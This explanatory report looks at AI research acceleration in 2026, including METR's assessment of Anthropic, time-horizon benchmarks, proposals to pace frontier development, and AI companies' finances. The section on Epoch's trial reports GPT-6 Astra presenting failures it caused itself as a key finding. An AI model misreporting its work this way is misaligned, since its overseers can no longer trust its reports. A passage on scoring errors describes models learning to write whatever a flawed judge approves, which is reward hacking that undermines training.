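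The most serious doubt concerns the middle stage, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and extra labor cannot fully replace it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple equation from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With compute fixed, ten times as much labor makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. But the equation assumes that labor can always make up for some missing compute. If every idea needed a fixed amount of compute, extra labor would add nothing once the chips were fully used.

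Good researchers can get more from the same chips by choosing experiments carefully, stopping bad ones early and trying ideas on small models first. Davidson warns that some methods may work only in very large models, so small experiments would never reveal them. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might then run out of discoveries they could make with those chips. Anthropic includes a similar condition in *When AI builds itself*, where it expects AI eventually to design its own successors "given enough compute" but does not consider this inevitable.

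### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

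The team's access was unusually good but limited. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team did not try out the unreleased models and that Anthropic refused some requests for data.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) as between March 2024 and October 2025.

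*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about test difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger.

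Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The data from public models alone could reflect a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model and an unchanged rate otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The team was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised by a true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. The finding is much weaker evidence about open-ended work, where success is harder to define.

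### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

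In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions in a chat program, and METR gave the result little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative. Even if staff are right about their own speed, their experiments may still have to wait for chips.

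Tadepalli thinks the 80% figure overstates AI's share of the total acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute for training models, but not in the compute for research. If AI lets researchers test three times as many ideas, a company has good reason to give them three times the compute. By the equation above, labor would then account for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%, which would reduce AI's share from 80% to 44%.

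Tadepalli infers this increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, without data on what the company did. AI would still be the reason for the increase. But the division matters for 2027 to 2029, because Anthropic can triple its research compute only by buying more chips or by taking them from training and customers. If much of the acceleration depended on this extra compute, it would fade when the supply of chips tightened.

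Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include detailed estimates of AI's contribution, data on better algorithms, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible commercial reason, and METR kept control of its conclusions, but readers have to trust METR's judgment where the public evidence is weakest. Anthropic also dropped, midway through the work, a planned check of how it divided compute between improving its models and making them safe.

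Anthropic seems to have been close to METR's view. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), calls it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic wrote in an amended filing for its share sale that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

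### What the assessment says about other developers

METR first examined only Anthropic's models. When it added other developers' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. For the whole field, 1.4 is probably the safer figure, since a company can double its own pace by catching up with competitors without speeding up the frontier.

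Other leading developers also have capable coding agents, so similar gains are plausible. But the gains depend on how good a company's unreleased models are, how much compute its researchers can use and how they organize their work. METR did not measure these factors at other companies, so even if the 80% figure for Anthropic is correct, it cannot be applied to OpenAI or Google.

### How far the loop could go

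Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger increase in research labor. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The overall rate of progress is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithms, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. Suppose each supplied half of past progress. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, overall progress can double in speed only if algorithms improve three times as fast (½ + 3 × ½ = 2). If algorithms supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

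Next, Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally. Progress in algorithms is then proportional to the square root of labor, so making progress two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labor has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the present increase in labor at about tenfold, equivalent to every researcher doing ten days of work each day.

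This agrees well with the staff's own figure of 12, but the polls are too weak to confirm it. Greenblatt had considered even a fourfold speed-up of this kind very unlikely in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The squaring also assumes that experiment compute stayed on its previous trend. If compute rose in step with labor, as Tadepalli supposes, a two- to threefold increase in both would be enough.

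Cotra then points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, within a year. A rough calculation shows that such forecasts depend heavily on how much progress each doubling of the pace requires. Anthropic's pace doubled while it made about two years of progress at the old rate. If another two years' worth doubles the pace again, that takes eight months at an average of three times the old rate. The next doubling takes four months and the one after that two, so the pace would grow without limit within about sixteen months. But if each doubling requires twice as much progress as the last, every doubling takes sixteen months, and the pace would keep rising exponentially without becoming infinite. We can't tell from a single doubling which scenario is closer to the truth.

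The acceleration surprised even people who expected rapid progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. They moved their forecasts of fully automated AI research forward to 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. Their surprise is a good reason to doubt the old model, but any new model based on a single year of data would also be weakly supported.

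Davidson concludes only that AI research may become fully automated sooner than expected, and treats whether an explosion would follow as a separate question. Davidson now thinks that better models increase research labor much more than previously assumed, and that research effort improves models slightly more. The evidence on the stage in between, how much extra labor increases research effort, changed little. Progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labor is almost useless without extra chips, but does not test the more moderate view that compute will become a limit once progress is several times faster than today.

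Davidson first wrote, on November 12, that the evidence ruled out strong versions of the compute bottleneck, but six days later weakened this to say only that the evidence counted against the most extreme version. The weaker claim is the better reading of the evidence, especially if Anthropic expanded its research compute during the year. METR saw no significant bottleneck over the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

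Davidson also points out that if progress doubled, people who doubt that AI supplied the extra labor must accept that either other inputs grew faster or each unit of effort now improves models more than before. The second possibility would also strengthen the loop.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, made the sceptical case in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but calculates that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than the benchmarks suggest, that large gains in AI's output bring much smaller gains in results, and that each further step takes exponentially more resources. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

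METR's report, which appeared five weeks later, weakens Naam's last point but doesn't refute it, because progress can double in pace without becoming runaway. His estimate of the loop's strength is easier to test. If the loop needs to be five to ten times stronger for progress to run away, *r* is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and by the formula above the loop should make software progress only 11% to 25% faster.

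METR's central figures imply a stronger loop. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it makes overall progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. By Cotra's reasoning, algorithms must then improve 2.1 to 2.5 times as fast, which gives an *r* between 0.5 and 0.6. At the bottom of METR's range, progress is only 1.1 times as fast and *r* is between 0.1 and 0.15, which agrees with Naam. So he is probably too pessimistic about the loop, but METR's uncertainty is wide enough that he could be right.

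This calculation assumes that the faster pace has leveled off. If it is still rising, the loop is stronger than calculated, and *r* could be greater than 1. If the speedup in 2026 was mostly a one-time gain from better coding tools, the loop is weaker.

An *r* of 0.5 would make a stall less likely, but AI progress would still depend on chips. The loop would roughly double the software progress that growth in compute and staff makes possible, so slower growth in either would slow software progress.

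### Proposals to slow development

People could also choose to slow AI progress. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. At the time, Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before. Critics can treat this as hypocrisy, but it also fits Amodei's argument that no company can safely slow down alone.

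In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and it would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The wait directly targets the feedback loop but would have a modest effect. Suppose a developer builds a much stronger model every six months and time horizons double every four months. If all progress stopped for 90 days in each cycle, the cycle would lengthen to nine months and the doubling time to six. Time horizons would still grow fourfold a year instead of eightfold. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

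David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The complaint is that large companies would shape rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Limiting the rules to frontier developers reduces this problem, but a company that reached the frontier later would still face costs that the first ones avoided. Lifland and colleagues want a much stronger measure, an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make automated researchers safe.

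Another difficulty is that an American law would not bind Chinese developers, whose best open models are only some months behind. Repeated waits of two or three months could therefore use up much of the American lead. A wait that applied in both countries would avoid this but would need some form of inspection.

Enforcement would be hard even in one country. Inspectors can count chips and look for large training runs, but they would need access to a company's internal records to learn whether a new model had helped design its successor. Tadepalli favors limits on research compute, which would be easier to check. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute. It expects these numbers to change if developers coordinate on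 a slower pace.

### Why a pause could look like a stall

In public data, a pause would look much like a technical failure. New models would stop appearing, the best test scores would stay flat, and companies might delay orders for chips. An observer who saw only release dates and scores could conclude that AI researchers had run out of ideas.

If developers only delayed releases, their best systems could keep improving in private, and there would be no stall. A year-long pause in building stronger systems would fit the definition of a stall, but governments and companies could reverse the decision that caused it. During the pause, researchers could test new methods on small models and save the ones that worked, so progress afterward might be unusually fast. A field that stalled because it had run out of workable methods would have no such reserve.

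A mandatory 90-day wait is too short to cause a stall by itself. Competing companies, and probably governments, would have to agree to a longer pause, and so far the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to regulate themselves. A pause long enough to count as a stall is therefore unlikely in 2027, but a serious accident could quickly increase political support for one.

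## Whether gains on tests carry over to real work

Most of the evidence for rapid progress comes from tasks that a computer can grade. This includes METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Customers also pay for work that no program can grade. If AI improved much more slowly at that work, whole sectors could fall short of investors' expectations while test scores kept rising.

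### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced its time horizons in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and achieving a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

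The researchers then timed skilled people on most of the tasks. They collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Each AI agent attempted every task about eight times. A program scored these attempts, and the researchers counted an attempt as a success if it reached the level of a competent person.

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, but there is no sharp cutoff, so Kwa and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each agent's results:

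*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half whatever β is. If *h* is ten hours and β is 0.86, the chance is 80% for a two-hour task and 12% for a hundred-hour task. This slope is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be less than three minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

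The ten hours in a ten-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes people. Agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed. Their chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon does not have a 50% chance on every ten-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

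The human times also come from people who were new to the project. In a small experiment on fixing METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times much better than the staff's. On that evidence, a 40-hour horizon may correspond to only two to eight hours of work for an experienced employee.

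### The doubling time, from seven months to 3.6

For models released between 2019 and early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026 METR enlarged the test to 228 tasks and recalculated. The results in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) depend heavily on the starting year, and somewhat on the tasks:

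| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

METR changed the test again for its update of November 20, 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year, compared with 3.4-fold at the original rate.

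Most of the drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 seems to date from 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, no faster than the rate METR had already found for models released since 2024, so the drop does not show that progress sped up during 2026. But the November figure is evidence against a slowdown. Early in 2026 a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' compute, but the pace had not fallen back by November.

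The growth rate of models' time horizons is much better established than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, all models' horizons would double and the growth rate would stay the same. An error that affected only the long tasks would be more serious, and METR had timed people on just five of the 31 longest tasks in its January set.

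*How to game the METR plot* makes the more basic objection that the steady trend follows almost automatically from the shape of the curve and from developers' efforts to improve at exactly these tasks. The complaint about developers is fair, and it is a reason to expect slower gains on work they have not trained models for. But the shape of the curve cannot produce the trend by itself, because the horizon would not rise if a new model solved no more tasks than the last one.

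### How tests can fake growth or a stall

Changing the tasks can change the apparent rate of progress even when the models stay the same. On METR's old task set, the horizon rose from 8.5 minutes for the GPT-4 of November 2023 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, a 16-fold increase. On the new set, it rose from 3.6 minutes to 214, a 59-fold increase. Over the 21 months between the two models' releases, the horizon doubled about every five months on the old set and about every three and a half on the new one.

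Some doublings are also easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates from data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, instead of assuming a steady relationship. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed this easy stretch between 2023 and 2025, which probably made progress in those years look faster than it was. The easy stretch can't explain the growth of 2026, when the leading models were already well past 30 minutes.

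A test is contaminated if a model has seen its questions or answers in training. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and most models score about the same when those tasks are left out. But METR (2026) found that leaving them out cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%. Contamination is one possible cause, though the model may also be unusually good at those tasks without having seen them. At the present rate, a 40% cut equals less than three months of progress, so an error of this size could distort a comparison between two models but could not produce the trend since 2019.

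Tests that have become too easy create the opposite problem. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved so much of the test that too few tasks remained to show how good it was. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Other tests have almost no room left for higher scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's puzzles. A far better model could gain at most two points on the first and a tenth of a point on the second. Anyone who followed only these two tests through 2027 would see almost no improvement and might mistake that for a stall.

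### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November update also included tasks that no program can grade. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

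The models had improved, however. A year earlier METR had rated all the models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, but it rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A design can apparently meet a minimum standard and still not be worth using. METR had only a few tasks of this kind, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish. The update is good evidence that there is a gap between the two kinds of task, though it only weakly indicates how fast the gap is closing.

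Reinforcement learning helps explain the gap, because it requires scores for a very large number of attempts. A computer can test 10,000 programs overnight, but an expert who spent an hour judging each of 10,000 research plans would need about five years of full-time work. The expert could also easily be wrong, because it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good.

Scoring errors do a lot of damage when good attempts are rare. Suppose 10 out of every 100 attempts by a model are good. A checker that is right 99% of the time approves about 10 good attempts and one bad one, so training mostly reinforces good work. A judge that is right 80% of the time approves 8 good attempts and 18 bad ones. More than two-thirds of the rewards then go to bad work, and the model may learn to write whatever the judge approves.

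The philosophy result matters because, if models could judge arguments as well as people do, developers could use them to score open-ended work cheaply and in any quantity. Better judges would probably speed up progress on many kinds of uncheckable work at once.

Skills learned on checkable tasks also carry over to some extent. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. For a given length, agents did worse on messier tasks, but their success rose at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau. All of these tasks had automatic scoring, so even the messier ones were messy only compared with other test tasks.

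### Tests closer to paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each agent receives the client's brief and files, and it passes a project only if human evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Nearly half of the failures involved work of poor quality, and more than a third involved incomplete or unusable files.

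In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Under METR's formula, with the slope used earlier, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% corresponds to a nearly fiftyfold increase in the time horizon, far more than the tenfold yearly growth on METR's tasks. This figure is crude because the slope comes from software tasks and may not suit animation or architecture. Still, there is no sign in these scores that AI is improving more slowly at paid work than at programming tests.

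Epoch AI's trial on its own work looks much less favorable. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results against a list of requirements that an employee would have to meet, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, met the employee standard.

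Some of the mistakes would worry an employer more than a low score would. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer drew a simple one.

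A model that scores 65% can complete far less than 65% of the work, because a piece of work may have to meet several requirements at once. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each with the same probability, independently of the others. At 65%, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time. At 80% it does so about 11% of the time, at 90% about 35%, and at 95% about 60%. Scores can therefore improve steadily for years while almost none of the work is usable as it stands, and the usable share can then rise rapidly once the score passes 90%.

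Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch partly automated that step and removed it from the test. Removing solved tasks keeps a test useful but hides some of the progress. If a model scores 100% on one task and 60% on four others, its average is 68%. Without the solved task, the average falls to 60%, although the model is no worse.

The Remote Labor Index and Epoch's trial conflict less than their headline results suggest. The index uses freelance projects, and clients write those briefs for strangers, so most of what the worker needs is in the brief. Epoch's employees also know the house style, what colleagues have already tried and which results will matter to readers. Epoch wants to know whether it can stop checking a model's work on a type of task, while the index gives credit for each finished project. A model that produced acceptable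 work 40% of the time would score well on the index but still be unfit to replace an employee.

### Whether the gap is closing

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, measures how often agents complete, without human help, the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. It groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

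Researchers still use the agents heavily because they can check the results. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

Ramez Naam, a futurist who doubts that AI research will go into runaway acceleration, treats the new figures as proof that the usual forecasts are badly wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time is 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively, and he finds that the gap has been growing. Those forecasts convert the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, so they are not METR's own measurements.

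OpenAI's figures partly support Naam when fitted to METR's formula. This calculation uses the geometric midpoints of the two groups, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as typical task lengths. The success rates then imply that the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents became much better at long tasks but hardly more dependable on short ones. The 80% figures are rough because they extrapolate to tasks much shorter than those in the data, but the October figure agrees with Naam's estimate.

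At 50% success, METR's test gives a task length of a working week, about 18 times the two hours implied by OpenAI's data. Much of this gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates presumably assume someone who knows it. Contractors took up to 18 times as long as METR's maintainers, so this difference could explain the whole gap, but only at the top of that range.

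Weak models may not be the only cause of slow growth at 80%. An agent may fail a task because the instructions are unclear or because it lacks access to a file. If 15% of tasks were impossible for such reasons, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's critics have also raised this problem. A company could fix many of these tasks without a better model, but until it does, they are part of real work.

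How long the gap lasts depends on which growth rate continues. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings. If horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach the level now forecast from test scores in about 18 months. If the 80% horizon kept growing as slowly as it seems to have grown at OpenAI, reaching that level would take nearly eight years. Seven months of data from one company is too little to show which rate will continue, but the rates differ enough that one would mean a short delay and the other a sector winter.

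The evidence fits a lag better than a permanent division between work that programs can check and work that they can't. People grade the Remote Labor Index, yet its scores rose as fast as those on almost any other test. Checkability doesn't explain OpenAI's results very well either. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Such code is fairly easy to test, so something else must make these tasks difficult, perhaps the size of the systems the code has to fit into.

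The lag between gains on tests and gains in real work will probably be shortest where a competent person can judge a finished piece of work by looking at it, as with an animation or a chart. Developers can pay for such judgments or train models to imitate them. The lag will probably be longest where nobody knows for months whether a decision was right, as in choosing a research direction, or where the standard for good work exists only in the habits of one workplace. Even there, the move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" METR's bar within a year is a reason to doubt that progress has stopped.

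## Whether the money will last

The lag between test scores and real work is expensive, because AI companies pay for chips and data centers long before customers pay for the work. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds up the capital spending planned for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The total of $828 billion includes some spending on warehouses and rockets. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the first four companies are spending nearly three times as much as two years ago.

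Commitments for later years are larger still. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. A Chinese summary of that count, 凤凰网's *3万亿美元！五大科技巨头集体为AI押上“天文账单”* (2026), divides it into about $1.3 trillion of future leases and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion, some of it in leases of up to 30 years. The companies define commitments differently, and the total includes unrelated items such as Meta's consumer hardware but leaves out existing debt and leases already running.

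This spending has used up the big technology companies' free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending), traditionally one of their strengths. In the third quarter it was negative at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX, and positive only at Microsoft. Oracle expects its free cash flow to turn positive again in 2028, partly with the help of loans from suppliers and advance payments from customers.

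A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit. If it buys $100 billion of chips and writes them off over five years, its free cash flow falls by $100 billion in the first year but its profit falls by only $20 billion. If it keeps buying $100 billion of chips every year, the yearly write-off reaches $100 billion in the fifth year. Current profits therefore look high at companies whose spending has grown quickly, and part of what they spend in 2026 will be deducted from their profits in 2029.

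### The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic published its accounts in October because it was about to sell shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from investor documents that the press obtained.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | nearly 50% | about 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | loss of $10.9 billion | profit of about $2.6 billion |
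| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from $1.50 in the second, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report that cites the Wall Street Journal. These figures exclude stock compensation. Including the $2.6 billion OpenAI paid in shares, the third-quarter loss was about $1.35 per dollar. Business customers now bring in more than half of the revenue. Growth had recovered after a slower period, as The Information reported in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But in October OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

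Anthropic's reported loss makes its business look much worse than it is. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, one of the largest any company has recorded. Of this, $72.4 billion came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it owed, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

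In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) explains that Anthropic had bought about $5 billion of compute at short notice, which costs far more than compute under long contracts. The loss also included a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, and OpenAI has been lowering its prices too.

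Anthropic has signed long contracts to replace the expensive short-term compute. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that its commitments stood at $518 billion in September. By early November they had reached $895 billion. Only $70 billion falls due in the next twelve months, which is about what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit before it sold any shares. A funding crisis at Anthropic in 2027 is therefore unlikely. The later years are more doubtful, because its revenue isn't guaranteed to cover the costs fixed by the contracts.

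### Circular deals

Some of the money invested in AI developers returns to the investors as revenue. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it on the cloud company's chips. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue, and the developer reports rapid growth in compute. The developer does use the chips, but no outside customer has paid for anything yet.

Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, which by June had committed $330 billion to them and Microsoft, according to *AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026). Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue also passes through the three companies' online marketplaces. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting shares as mainly strategic business partners. In July, Alphabet reported an 82% rise in cloud revenue (PYMNTS, *Tech Giants' $724 Billion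 AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry*, 2026), but outsiders could not easily tell how much of it came from companies that Alphabet had helped finance.

The danger of circular financing depends on how much of a developer's costs its own customers cover. OpenAI's customers covered slightly less than half in the third quarter, when it earned $10 billion and spent $20.9 billion. Anthropic's customers covered nearly all of its operating costs, so the charge of circularity is much weaker there for now. The charge would become stronger if revenue failed to keep up with the $895 billion of commitments. A supplier that owns shares in a customer can lose both its sales and the value of those shares if the customer fails.

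### The change of mood in the autumn

On October 30, the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large and mostly technology-related companies, lost more than $1 trillion of market value. A poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel contributed to the fall, which was only 2.9% in the wider Nasdaq index.

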